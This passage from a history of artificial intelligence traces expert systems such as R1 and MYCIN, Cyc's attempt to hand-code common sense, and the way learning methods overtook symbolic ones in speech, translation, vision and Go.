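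| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules changed every year |

In late 1979, six experts checked R1's work on 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details that the human editors didn't work out. DEC expected R1 to get at least 90 per cent of orders right before long, but from May to December 1980 employees filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. McDermott divided the causes into five roughly equal groups, two of which were bad input and users' misunderstandings. That leaves real errors by R1 in about 24 per cent of orders, which is what 12 mistakes in 50 orders would suggest, so R1 hadn't got worse and DEC had expected too much.

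The program did improve. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy, and that it saved DEC an estimated $25 million a year. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gives the same savings figure.

Polit, who worked at DEC, thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC set up a group of 12 people to maintain R1, and its programmers needed about three months to become proficient in the rule language. Changing half of 6,200 rules every year means changing about a dozen every working day. Changing the rules became so difficult that DEC developed a new rule language to rewrite the program in.

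### The acquisition bottleneck and brittleness

Getting knowledge out of experts and into a program was so slow that researchers called it the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. When the R1 prototype had 250 rules, McDermott guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had three times as many rules. The experts couldn't list everything they knew, but they could spot a mistake in a configuration and explain what R1 should have done, and that usually reminded them of several other things. They swore they had told McDermott everything about two parts of the task, so he wrote fixed procedures for those parts. The experts were wrong, and his team had to replace the procedures with rules.

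Even the program's purpose was hard to get right. About a fifth of orders were incomplete, and one of the main reasons for developing R1 was to add the missing parts. R1 had been in use for six months before a plant manager mentioned, in July 1980, that these additions made its output less useful. The plant normally assembled the parts it had while someone asked the customer about the rest.

The second problem was brittleness, meaning that expert systems tended to work well on familiar cases and fail badly on slightly different ones. R1 at first laid out a computer's cabinets in a straight line, as if every room were indefinitely long, so it couldn't calculate the length of some cables. A technician who had never configured a computer would have known that the cabinets had to fit in the room. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) explain that most of such a system's interesting behaviour comes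 from ready-made tactics and knowledge that experts have spelled out, not from first principles. If the experts haven't covered a case, the program has little to fall back on. Programs that did reason from first principles were usually too slow for large practical problems.

Adding another rule often doesn't solve the problem. Heckerman gives the example of a program with the rule "if the alarm sounds, then there is a burglary", where an earthquake can also set off the alarm. When the radio reports an earthquake, the program becomes more confident that the alarm sounded, and therefore that there was a burglary. A person would become less confident of a burglary, because the earthquake explains the alarm. If the programmer added a rule that earthquakes count against burglaries, news of an earthquake would lower the program's confidence in a burglary even when nobody had heard an alarm.

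To be safe, the programmer needs a separate rule for every combination of observations, which is the combinatorial explosion again. Brittleness makes the bottleneck worse, because experts have to supply more rules for cases they have never thought about. Lenat's Cyc project later tried to fix brittleness with a huge store of common-sense knowledge, while other researchers avoided hand-written rules by having programs learn from data.

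### The Fifth Generation and the end of the boom

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build a new type of computer for AI. Many processors would work in parallel to draw logical conclusions from large stores of knowledge. The planners also wanted people to talk to the machines in ordinary language, and hoped the machines would translate between languages and understand speech and pictures. Polit recalls that American companies became interested in building expert systems at about the time of this project and wide press coverage of AI.

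The project ended in 1992. Its researchers had built working parallel machines and the software to run them, but not computers that could converse or understand pictures as people do. Few companies wanted the hardware, and ordinary processors had meanwhile become much faster and cheaper. The project was a good test of whether special machines for logic were worth building. It was a poor test of the knowledge principle, because if competence depends mainly on knowledge, drawing conclusions faster would not help much.

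It is unclear how widely companies used expert systems at the height of the boom. An exhibition text from the Computer History Museum (1985) mentions several hundred in industry, for tasks from canning soup to planning space missions. Yet *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes its system as one of very few rule-based expert systems ever to become operational. The gap is probably due to different standards for what counts as in use.

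Some sales pitches were unimpressive. Software Memories' *AI memories* recalls that Teknowledge, a leading vendor, used a wine adviser with about 40 rules as its standard demonstration. When the writer suggested something more serious, the company said it lacked the resources, which made him wonder how hard the technology was to use.

Many customers had also bought expensive computers designed to run LISP. By 1987 ordinary workstations could run the same programs for much less, and the market for LISP machines collapsed. Many expert-system companies shrank or closed over the next few years. These failures undermined promises of cheap expertise, but they do not count against the knowledge principle. If a program's competence depends on how much knowledge it contains, and people have to enter all of that knowledge by hand, a competent program should be expensive to build.

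Rule-based software stayed in everyday use after the boom, though it was usually not called AI. Tax programs, hospital systems that warn of dangerous drug combinations and banks' checks on payments all use rules that people wrote. Companies still sell tools for writing such rules. The manual for one of these tools, LispWorks' *KnowledgeWorks and Prolog User Guide* (2017), refers readers to Buchanan and Shortliffe's book on MYCIN.

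### From many narrow programs to a general one

The knowledge principle is easier to test than the physical symbol system hypothesis, because researchers can keep a program's method the same and change the knowledge it contains. McDermott more or less did this with R1, which came to handle complex orders mainly because he added rules. Clancey and Cooper did something close to the reverse. They kept MYCIN's rules but made its arithmetic cruder, and the treatments it recommended hardly changed. Both results support the principle within a narrow field.

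Expert systems like R1 and MYCIN don't show that enough narrow knowledge adds up to general intelligence. It would help to know whether what a program already knows makes each new field easier to add. DEC's experience gives a partial answer. Two employees extended R1 to another VAX model in 1980, and could reuse much of its knowledge because the machines were similar. But when DEC introduced XSEL, a related program that helped salespeople choose components, it had to train more people to maintain it. The Stanford team removed the medical rules from MYCIN and used the rest, which they called EMYCIN, to build expert systems in other fields. They didn't have to program the reasoning again, but experts in each field still had to supply the rules.

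Even a large collection of such programs would have trouble with a question that involves two of their fields, or none of them. Feigenbaum and Lenat recognized this and added the breadth hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a program that faces unexpected situations must also be able to fall back on increasingly general knowledge and draw analogies with specific facts from distant fields. MYCIN and R1 could not be used to test this, because neither had any general knowledge to fall back on.

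## Cyc and the attempt to write down common sense

In 1984 Douglas Lenat set out to build the kind of program the breadth hypothesis called for. Cyc (from "encyclopedia") was to hold the everyday knowledge that MYCIN and R1 lacked, and people would enter it by hand. Lenat and Mary Shepherd began the work at MCC, a research consortium that American companies had formed in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. Lenat's company Cycorp took it over in 1995, and no other project based on the knowledge principle has run longer.

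Two of Lenat's earlier programs had stopped making discoveries. He gave the first, AM, about a hundred simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It found prime numbers, among other things, but then got stuck on trivial arithmetic. Its successor, Eurisko, could invent rules of thumb as well as concepts, but it stalled too. Lenat had expected computing time to be the limit, but he decided that both programs had started with far too little knowledge.

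### The threshold claim

Lenat and Feigenbaum's *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987, expanded 1991) sets out the theory behind the project. It argues that people learn at the edge of what they already know, so a program that knows little will learn slowly, and one that knows a lot should learn faster and faster. Lenat and Feigenbaum planned three stages. First, people would write down a large, broad store of everyday knowledge. Once the store was big enough, the program would learn more from reading than from people adding entries by hand. When it had caught up with human knowledge, it would do its own research.

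Cyc's store of general knowledge was also meant to fix brittleness. Cyc's proponents gave the example of a skin-disease program that diagnoses measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. A program that also had general knowledge about cars and living things could avoid this mistake.

Unlike Newell and Simon, Cyc's creators estimated how much knowledge would be enough. They expected a significant improvement from under a million frames (a frame is the program's record of one concept), which would take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. They had three estimates of how much people know. An encyclopedia with 30,000 articles and 30 frames per article gives 900,000 frames. Four new memories an hour from birth to adulthood gives about 800,000. A Japanese dictionary project had 200,000 words in each of a few languages, which gets near a million only if the same concept is counted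 again in every language.

Lenat and Feigenbaum thought 20 to 50 per cent of common-sense knowledge would be enough. They reasoned that if someone draws an analogy to a randomly chosen concept, a listener who knows 30 per cent of all concepts will recognize it 30 per cent of the time. This assumes that useful analogies are spread evenly over everything people know, and they admitted they had no data on this. They also said the evidence that the programme could be finished in the twentieth century was only "suggestive", and insisted that progress depends on experiments that can falsify the researchers' hypotheses.

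### From a sentence to a rule

Cyc's staff went through encyclopedia articles sentence by sentence. They were less interested in what the writer stated than in what the writer assumed every reader knew. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the example "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet". Readers know that the wet head is the horse's, because horses have heads and barns don't. Before entering this, a staff member looks for the most general version that is still normally true, such as "animals have heads". In simplified notation:

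(∀x) (is-a(x, Animal) ⇒ (∃h) (is-a(h, Head) ∧ has-part(x, h)))

In words, every animal has a head. Under further rules, a thing with a head has only one, no two horses share a head, and a horse keeps the same head all its life.

Cyc's staff gave the program the biologists' classification of living things and added one general rule: assume two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other. For 10,000 kinds of living thing, this saved them from entering a separate rule, such as "no moose is a mouse", for each of about 50 million pairs.

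### A first step and a smile

Lenat and Marcus show how the program draws a conclusion, using the question of whether a person, p, is smiling as they watch their daughter, d, walk for the first time.

1. A daughter is one of a person's children, and people love their children, so p loves d.
2. Someone who sees an event knows who is acting and what they are doing, so p knows that d is walking.
3. A first step is a significant accomplishment, and d has never walked before, so p has found out that d has accomplished something significant.
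4. People are happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant, so p is happy.
5. People smile when something makes them happy, so p is smiling.

The program proves that p is smiling by assuming that p is *not* smiling and combining statements until two contradict each other. It then answers "why?" with the list of steps.

Every rule in this chain has exceptions. If six rules each held 95 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all six would hold about 74 per cent of the time. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each of those steps held 99 per cent of the time, again independently, all of them would hold only about 37 per cent of the time.

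Cyc therefore gathers arguments for and against each answer and applies further rules to choose between them. Suppose most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, most people in Vitoria speak Basque, and Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Cyc chooses the argument that he speaks Basque, because the fact about his city is more specific. The team had tried certainty factors like MYCIN's and dropped them. Lenat (1995) explains in *CYC* that such numbers become unmanageable when dozens of people make them up for hundreds of thousands of rules.

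### Microtheories

Nobody can keep millions of statements free of contradictions, so Cyc's designers split its statements into contexts, called microtheories, and required consistency only within each one. One microtheory assumes healthy, sighted people and enough light, and includes the rule that you can usually see people's noses. Another describes total darkness, where you can't see anything. When the program carries a rule from one to the other, it must add the assumptions that the two don't share. The rule then becomes that you can usually see people's noses *if there is enough light*, which doesn't contradict seeing nothing in the dark.

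Cyc can name several Jedi in its StarWars context and answer that there are none in its RealWorld context. By 2023 it had about 10,000 named contexts.

This is a sensible answer to the critics of logicism, but someone has to decide where each statement belongs. Outside researchers who studied a version of Cyc reported in 2010 that a trained specialist could easily need several minutes to place one. McCarthy had observed that people need common sense to draw the boundary around a problem, and Cyc's staff were using their own to place each statement.

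Speed was another difficulty, because a logic that can express nearly anything people say is extremely slow to reason with. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, thinks Lenat at first saw finding correct inferences as the main problem. To speed up reasoning, Lenat's team wrote special-purpose reasoners, such as one for quadratic equations and one for balancing chemical equations. They had 20 by 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. Lenat admitted that the general theorem prover had timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and that his team had quietly switched it off about ten years earlier.

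In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum said that intelligence needs no sophisticated, undiscovered way of controlling reasoning. Cyc's 1,100 reasoners look like evidence against this, but they had also classed methods of reasoning as a kind of knowledge. Under that definition, almost any repair to the program confirms that knowledge is what matters.

### The deadlines

Lenat's three-page editorial *When Will Machines Learn?* (1989) made the boldest forecast. Its tongue-in-cheek answer to the title was "September 1, 1994". Cyc had about half a million entries when he wrote it. Lenat expected ten times as many by mid-1990 and ten times as many again by the end of 1994, when it would take less effort to let the program learn mostly on its own.

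| Forecast | Due | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1987: under a million frames bring a significant improvement | Mid-1990s | 100,000 concepts and a million axioms, but no published measure of improvement |
| 1987: a decade of hand-coding and a decade of reading give human-level breadth and depth | About 2007 | Not met then or since |
| 1989: 50 million entries, then learning mostly alone | End of 1994 | About a million hand-written axioms, and people still writing them |
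| 1995: "very high" hopes for language understanding and machine learning | 2005 | Some help from software, but people still checked each axiom |
| 2001: 100 million statements, with help from the public | 2007 | Far short; about 24.5 million even in 2017 |

The units in the table don't match, partly because the team changed its representation language around 1990 and had to enter much of the material again. But Lenat's 1995 article allows a comparison between the plan and the result. He recalled that the plan had been to write a million axioms by hand as a "critical mass", after which learning would begin in the mid-1990s. By 1995 the project had, by his own count, a million axioms, but he wrote that it was "moving toward the transition point".

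In the same article he called the exact number of axioms a red herring, with good reason. Cyc had about a thousand occupations, and one rule that occupations rarely overlap replaced a million statements such as "surgeons are rarely masons". But if the number of axioms doesn't measure how much knowledge a program contains, it can't show how close the program is to a threshold either.

By 2016 Cyc had 15 million rules, and Lenat said it was ready for the real world, according to WIRED's *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016). It still had not begun to teach itself by reading. *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) puts the total at about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, which is four times the money and ten times the labour estimated in 1987.

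### Customers and closed doors

Cyc's defenders can point to real users. WIRED reports that Goldman Sachs used Cyc to monitor its computer systems, and that a leaked document suggests the US National Security Agency used it to look for terrorist threats. The Cleveland Clinic used it to find patients for clinical studies. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), a doctor could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", and the software was supposed to give its reasons for each patient it chose.

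Those reasons may be Cyc's best feature. In another medical project, researchers had statistical links between mutations and diseases, many of them spurious. Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each link. One chain led from a mutation to early osteoporosis in about ten steps. It implied that the patient should also have slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check in the records.

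The Cleveland work also produced the most relevant evidence for the breadth hypothesis. Lenat said in 2019 that it had needed about 120,000 new assertions, and that 95 per cent of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions were already in its knowledge base. If so, general knowledge did make a new field easier to add, which the history of R1 could not show. But the figure comes from the seller, and nobody compared Cyc with an ordinary database system without common-sense knowledge. Critics say that Cyc's known commercial uses are the kind that other companies handle with standard software.

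Outsiders had little means of judging Cyc. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who both favour giving machines explicit knowledge, complained that Cyc's developers had published astonishingly little for a project of its size. Several organizations had evaluated it privately, but none of the results became public. Cycorp did release a free subset, OpenCyc, but it consisted mainly of classifications. The company withdrew it in 2017, saying that people were mistaking it for Cyc itself. A poor result with OpenCyc would have been weak evidence about the full program, which few outsiders could access.

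The computer scientist Pedro Domingos has called Cyc a catastrophic failure. Liu concludes more cautiously that there is still no evidence of general intelligence in it after 40 years. Cycorp has supported itself with commercial work since about 2016, so Cyc is a modest business success, but that is not what its founders set out to test.

### Letting a language model do the reading

Lenat wrote his last major paper with Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, and died a month after the date on the paper. They argued that language models and systems like Cyc have opposite weaknesses. The chatbots of early 2023 invented references and made silly mistakes, such as saying there was no way to know whether Romeo dies during *Romeo and Juliet*. Cyc could justify its answers, but they conceded that it was often too slow and that its knowledge was often too narrow or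 shallow.

Lenat and Marcus proposed that Cyc check a language model's statements, supply the reasoning behind them, and generate millions or billions of common-sense statements to train new models on. The language model would translate English into Cyc's logical language. When the team asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date, the result looked almost right at first, but it represented the date as the thing that touched the object. Lenat and Marcus thought even a garbled translation might be a useful start for Cyc to correct. They did not report a test of the combined system.

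Reading was the second stage of the 1987 plan, and the hand-written store was supposed to make it possible. Now a program without any such store was to do the reading for Cyc. In 1989 Lenat had seen only two ways for a machine to acquire human-scale knowledge: raise it like a child in a suitable body, or write the knowledge down. Language models took a third way, by training on text from the start. That counts heavily against the claim that hand-coding had to come first, but it is no evidence against the knowledge principle itself, since these models also hold a vast amount of specific knowledge.

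Some researchers still want something like Cyc. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), a group of more than 30 that includes people who worked on Cyc, write in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that the goal of a comprehensive, general-purpose knowledge resource persists.

### A threshold that can always be higher

Without specific numbers, the claim behind Cyc is that a program will learn by itself once it has enough knowledge. If a program with a million assertions doesn't, it follows only that the program needs more than a million. The same is true at 30 million, so no failure can contradict the claim.

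The evidence still counts somewhat against the claim. Suppose someone in 1984 gave the claim a 50 per cent chance of being true and thought that N, if it existed, was equally likely to lie in each tenfold range between 100,000 and a billion assertions. A failure at a million should have lowered that chance to 43 per cent, and a failure at 30 million to about 28 per cent. Someone who believed the 1987 estimate and treated a frame as roughly one assertion should have given up the claim after a failure at a million. The two conclusions differ mostly because the first person allowed for a much higher N.

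Lenat was more realistic about his chances than his predicted dates suggest. In 1995 he wrote that he and Shepherd had begun "knowing we had little chance of success", and a profile, *Doug Lenat*, quotes him as saying it is wise to take a 2 to 10 per cent chance to change how the world works. A project with a small chance of success can be reasonable, but the people running it still need some way to tell, before the money runs out, whether it is working.

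In 1989, Lenat said that each new fact was taking less and less work to enter. If knowledge helps a program acquire more knowledge, the work per fact should fall well before any threshold. The totals allow a crude check. The first 100 person-years produced about a million axioms, or 10,000 per person-year, and the next 1,900 produced roughly 29 million, or about 15,000 per person-year. Most of that gain seems to have come after 2015, when Cycorp was probably adding mainly rules for particular customers. Such rules are easier to write than common sense because businesses have often written them down already.

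## How learning methods overtook symbolic ones, task by task

Outsiders could not compare Cyc with other programs because its evaluations stayed private. In speech recognition, translation, image recognition and Go, however, programs built on hand-written knowledge and programs that learned from data were eventually scored on the same tests. The learning programs did better on all four tasks, but this took decades, and in Go they combined learning with tree search, one of symbolic AI's oldest methods.

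### Speech

In 1971 a study group led by Allen Newell proposed a five-year American project on understanding speech. Newell never set a test for the physical symbol system hypothesis, but his group set a precise one here. By 1976 a program should accept connected speech from many speakers, with a 1,000-word vocabulary and a restricted grammar. It should misunderstand fewer than 10 per cent of sentences and use about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech. DARPA paid for the work, and Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, give the results:

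| System | Sentences misunderstood | Million instructions per second of speech | Words the grammar allowed next, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 5% | 28 | 33 |
| Hearsay-II | 9% or 26%, depending on the grammar | 85 | 33 or 46 |
| HWIM | 56% | 500 | 196 |
| SDC | 76% | 92 | 105 |

Only Harpy and Hearsay-II, both from Carnegie Mellon University, were tested on the same sentences. HWIM and SDC had harder grammars, so their scores are weaker evidence of how good their methods were.

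Hearsay-II, the more ambitious design, had separate modules for sounds, syllables, words and grammar. These wrote their guesses on a shared "blackboard", and a scheduler chose which to pursue next. Harpy's designers instead combined all this knowledge beforehand into one network of 15,000 nodes, in which every path was a permitted sentence. Harpy followed many paths at once and dropped any whose score fell too far behind the best.

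Erman and colleagues, who built Hearsay-II, thought Harpy won because it could keep doubtful paths open for longer. It also had better rules for how neighbouring words run together, and it took little computation to run, which had allowed more tuning.

People had written the grammar and the pronunciations for both programs, so this was not yet a success for learning methods. But Harpy had borrowed its network from Dragon, James Baker's program, which treated speech as a hidden Markov process. In such a process, a speaker moves through unseen states, each of which produces sounds with certain probabilities. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* reports that Dragon got 51 per cent of sentences wrong over a range of tasks, against 69 per cent for Hearsay-II's predecessor, but ran five to ten times slower. Harpy kept the network but dropped the probabilities of moving from one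 state to the next.

Reddy called the project one of the few cases in AI of a five-year prediction that came true on time and within budget.

At IBM, a group under Frederick Jelinek kept the probabilities and estimated them from data. As Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, explains, the program looks for the word sequence W that best accounts for the sound A:

best W = the W that maximizes P(A | W) × P(W)

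The first factor is the probability that someone saying W would produce that sound. The second is the probability that anyone would say W, which IBM estimated by counting how often each word followed the two before it in a large body of text. Jelinek's group was sure that grammar would do better than these crude counts, but adding parts of speech didn't help. By 1984 its system could take dictation with a 5,000-word vocabulary roughly as fast as people spoke when they paused between words.

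DARPA began a new speech programme in 1986 with regular shared tests. Sphinx-II, a statistical system from Carnegie Mellon, had the highest accuracy in 1992 (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014, *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*). In 2011 Microsoft researchers used a neural network to cut the older statistical methods' share of wrong words in a test on telephone calls from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent. Statistical methods had taken about 18 years to get from Dragon to the top of the shared tests, and neural networks overtook them almost 20 years later.

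### Translation

The first careful measurements of machine translation went badly for hand-written rules. ALPAC (1966), a US National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs, concluded that no program had translated general scientific text without human help, and that none would soon. In tests it cited, people who read Russian physics papers in raw machine translation understood 29 per cent less than people who read human translations, and read 21 per cent more slowly. Even after editors corrected the machine output, comprehension was 13 per cent lower than with human translations. One program translated "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets", and another translated "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics".

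ALPAC measured how useful existing translation programs were, not the limits of a theory. After eight years, a project at Georgetown University still needed human editors, and the edited translations cost more than fully human ones and took slightly longer. The US government stopped funding machine translation.

In 1987, Jelinek's group applied its speech formula to French and English, using the statistical approach to translation that Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949. A conference reviewer rejected IBM's first results in 1988, saying that everyone had recognized Weaver's idea as mistaken by 1950 and that "the crude force of computers is not science".

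*A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1990) describes a method that needs no rules of French. To translate a French sentence F, the program looks for the English sentence E that maximizes P(F | E) × P(E). P(F | E) favours faithfulness to the French, and P(E) favours good English. To estimate P(F | E), the program learns how many French words each English word tends to produce, which ones, and where they go in the sentence.

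It learned this from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which appear in both languages. At first, it treated every French word as an equally likely translation of every English one. From the proceedings, it learned that "not" usually becomes two words, "ne" and "pas". It also gave "bravo" a 99 per cent chance as the translation of "hear", because English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking ones shout "Bravo!"

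The translations were promising but far from usable. In a test on 73 new sentences with a vocabulary of about 1,000 English words, 5 per cent matched the official translation exactly, and the researchers themselves judged 48 per cent to be reasonable.

Learning did not come out ahead in the first good comparison with commercial programs, which relied mainly on hand-written dictionaries and rules. White, O'Connell and O'Mara (1994), in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies*, had 30 people judge translations of the same French texts. The commercial program XLT outscored IBM's system, now named Candide, on comprehension questions (0.851 to 0.781, out of 1), fluency (0.554 to 0.524) and how much of the original information survived (0.786 to 0.638). Candide did beat Systran, the best-known commercial program, on comprehension, by 0.781 to 0.684.

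Wilks, a critic from the symbolic side, argued in *Stone Soup and the French Room* (1994) that purely statistical translation had reached a ceiling at around 40 per cent of sentences. He attributed the later progress of IBM's Candide system to linguistic knowledge that IBM had added, as in the folk tale where a soup made from a stone gets its flavour from the other ingredients. IBM had added some such knowledge, including a step, described in *The Candide System for Machine Translation* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 1994), that lets the program treat "parle" and "parlent" as forms of one verb. Candide accurately translated 45 per cent of short sentences from the parliamentary proceedings in 1992 and 62 per cent in 1993.

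Wilks also named a sentence he could not imagine any serious statistical method getting right: "The soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall." To translate it into a language with grammatical gender, a translator has to know that the women are more likely to fall than the soldiers. He was probably right about the statistical methods of 1994, which used three words at a time. But today's language models learn from much longer passages and usually handle such sentences well.

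In 2005, Google's statistical system came first in the US government's shared tests of translation from Arabic and from Chinese, well ahead of Systran. The tests' automatic score counts word sequences that also occur in human translations, which probably favours statistical programs somewhat. But by 2007 Google had also replaced Systran with its statistical system on its own website. Learning methods had overtaken hand-written rules roughly 20 years after IBM's first experiments and nearly 60 years after Weaver's proposal. In 2016 Google switched to a neural network, which made about 60 per cent fewer errors than the statistical system when people compared translations of simple sentences.

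### Vision

Until 2012, the best programs for recognizing objects in photographs relied on features that people had designed. One of the most popular, SIFT, divides a small patch of an image into 16 squares and records how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions within each square. This gives a list of 128 numbers that stays much the same when the object is rotated or the light changes. But these recognition programs still learned from examples which features went with which object.

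In the ImageNet contest, entrants trained their programs on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. A program made five guesses per test photograph and failed if none was right. The winners failed on 28.2 per cent of photographs in 2010 and 25.8 per cent in 2011. In 2012 the best system with hand-designed features failed on 26.2 per cent, while AlexNet, which learned its own features, failed on 15.3 per cent. AlexNet's lead of almost 11 points, compared with the previous year's improvement of 2.4, persuaded most of the field within a year or two that learned features were better. By 2015 the winning network's error rate was 3.6 per cent.

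### Go

Go has too many possible moves for the kind of search that won at chess, and nobody had written a good formula for evaluating a position. The best programs of the early 2010s played like strong amateurs. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks for the judgments that people could not write down. One network, trained first on 30 million positions from human games, estimated how likely a good player was to choose each move. Another estimated who would win from a given position.

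A tree search then used both estimates. At each step it followed the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P / (1 + N)

where Q is the average result so far of positions reached through that move, P is the first network's estimate for the move, N is how often the search has already tried it, and c sets the balance (in a slightly simplified form). A move that looks promising gets early attention, which fades unless the results are good.

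AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat the European champion 5–0. In March 2016, 19 years after Deep Blue's victory at chess, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

Goel's *Looking back, looking ahead* counts the tree search as symbolic machinery. DeepMind's 2017 version, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself and beat the program that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. Search made it much stronger, raising its rating from 3,055 for the network alone to 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. These results therefore refuted the idea that people must supply a program's judgement, but supported Newell and Simon's idea that a program solves problems by searching selectively.

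### What a shared test changed

Pierce, who chaired ALPAC, also attacked speech recognition. In a 1969 letter he complained that researchers built elaborate systems that did very little or failed in obscure ways, so that nobody learned anything definite. The work, he wrote, had been "an experience, not an experiment". *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary (Liberman 2010), describes how researchers eventually answered him. They compared different methods on the same training and test data, and a computer scored the results using a measure everyone knew in advance. Jelinek's group worked this way at IBM. In 1986 Charles Wayne of DARPA made this approach a condition of funding, and some researchers complained that it felt like being back in kindergarten.

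A shared test made failures of both symbolic and learning methods much harder to explain away. If a program is tested alone, its designer can blame a bad result on the difficulty of the task or the slowness of the computer. Those explanations are much less convincing when a rival does well on the same sentences with similar machines. The designer also can't choose the questions, as Winograd could for SHRDLU.

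Frequent scores also revealed improvements too small to notice by comparing two demonstrations, such as a gain of 3 per cent. These gains added up, and Liberman credits them, rather than any single breakthrough, with making speech recognition and translation usable by 2010.

Shared tests also changed researchers' minds. In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, Bob Moore recalls hearing Jelinek speak in 1984 and being sure the statistical approach could not be useful. He gradually came to accept it after seeing Jelinek often at DARPA meetings from about 1989.

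However, the tests somewhat favored learning programs. A learning program needs many examples and a score to improve, and a shared test supplies both. Hand-written programs can explain their answers, and people can correct them one rule at a time, but these tests did not measure either advantage.

### Why learning came late

Learning methods had also gone decades without much success. The best-known argument against them was Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969), which people often remember as a proof that neural networks don't work. The book analysed a machine in which many units each receive part of an image, and a final unit adds up their weighted signals and outputs yes if the sum is large enough. According to Chauvet, the things this machine cannot compute include parity (whether the number of black dots is odd) and connectedness (whether a figure is all in one piece).

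The result about parity is precise. For an image of n dots, at least one unit must look at all n of them. In outline, the proof goes as follows:

1. Parity depends only on the number k of black dots, not on where they are. If a machine computes parity, we can therefore average its weighted sum over every rearrangement of the dots and still get the right answers.
2. The averaged sum depends only on k. If no unit looks at more than m dots, it is a polynomial in k of degree at most m.
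3. The right answer alternates between odd and even as k goes from 0 to n, so the polynomial, measured from the threshold, has to change sign n times.
4. A polynomial of degree m can change sign at most m times, so m must be at least n.

Rosenblatt's Perceptron had a 400-pixel camera, so one unit would have needed input from all 400 pixels. That defeats the purpose of a machine meant to combine many simple, local observations.

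The proof covers only machines whose adjustable weights are all in the final step. Minsky and Papert knew that networks with more layers could do more, but they suspected that studying them would be sterile, and they said researchers should check this. Their guess was unproven but reasonable, since nobody then had a good way to train such networks.

Backpropagation supplied the training method. Others had worked out the mathematics in the 1970s, but it became widely known through the 1986 paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams. The difficulty is to decide how much an intermediate unit contributed to an error in the output. Units that are simply on or off give no help, because a tiny change in a weight usually changes nothing. With units that respond smoothly, the program can calculate each unit's share of the error, δ, by working backwards from the output:

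δⱼ = (how steeply unit j is responding) × Σₖ wⱼₖ δₖ

A unit's share of the error depends on the shares of the units it feeds, weighted by the strength of its connections to them. The program then adjusts the strength of every connection slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

AlexNet came 26 years after that paper, largely because data and computing power were lacking. Brown and colleagues wrote that Weaver's idea had met theoretical objections, but that the real obstacles were also weak computers and a lack of machine-readable text. By 1990 computers were about 100,000 times faster than in 1950, but training Candide still took 3,600 hours of processor time, or ten days on 15 machines. Text was still scarce too. Of the 75 million different three-word sequences in Candide's training text, 71 per cent occurred only once, which is too few times to estimate their probabilities well.

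Many able people had meanwhile concluded that learning was a dead end. In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that no statistical model could tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one if neither had occurred before. Liberman notes that later work disproved this. In the late 1970s a student at MIT's AI laboratory quoted one of his professors as saying, "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake."

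Decades without success do not refute a method, since learning had also gone decades without success by 1985 and later succeeded. Its supporters had made the same excuse as supporters of symbolic AI, that they didn't yet have enough of something they needed. The excuse turned out to be true for learning, because scores on shared tests rose as text and computing power became available. Cyc grew too, but without a comparable public record of improvement. An observer in 1985 could not have known which side's excuse was true, but could have asked both sides to measure their progress as they got more of what they lacked.

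### The Bitter Lesson

In his essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the machine learning pioneer Richard Sutton (2019) concluded from these cases that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers build what they know about a task into their methods, which helps at first but later holds them back. Simpler methods that can use far more computing then overtake theirs.

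The growth of computing power explains why researchers keep being surprised. If the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every 18 months, it grows only fourfold during a three-year project, and expert knowledge can easily improve results more than that increase does. Over 20 years, the computing power grows about 10,000-fold.

Sutton names two methods that can use such growth, learning and search. In his account, both beat knowledge that people put in by hand. This does not mean that learning beats symbols, because search was central to symbolic AI from the start, and one of his main examples, Deep Blue, hardly learned at all.

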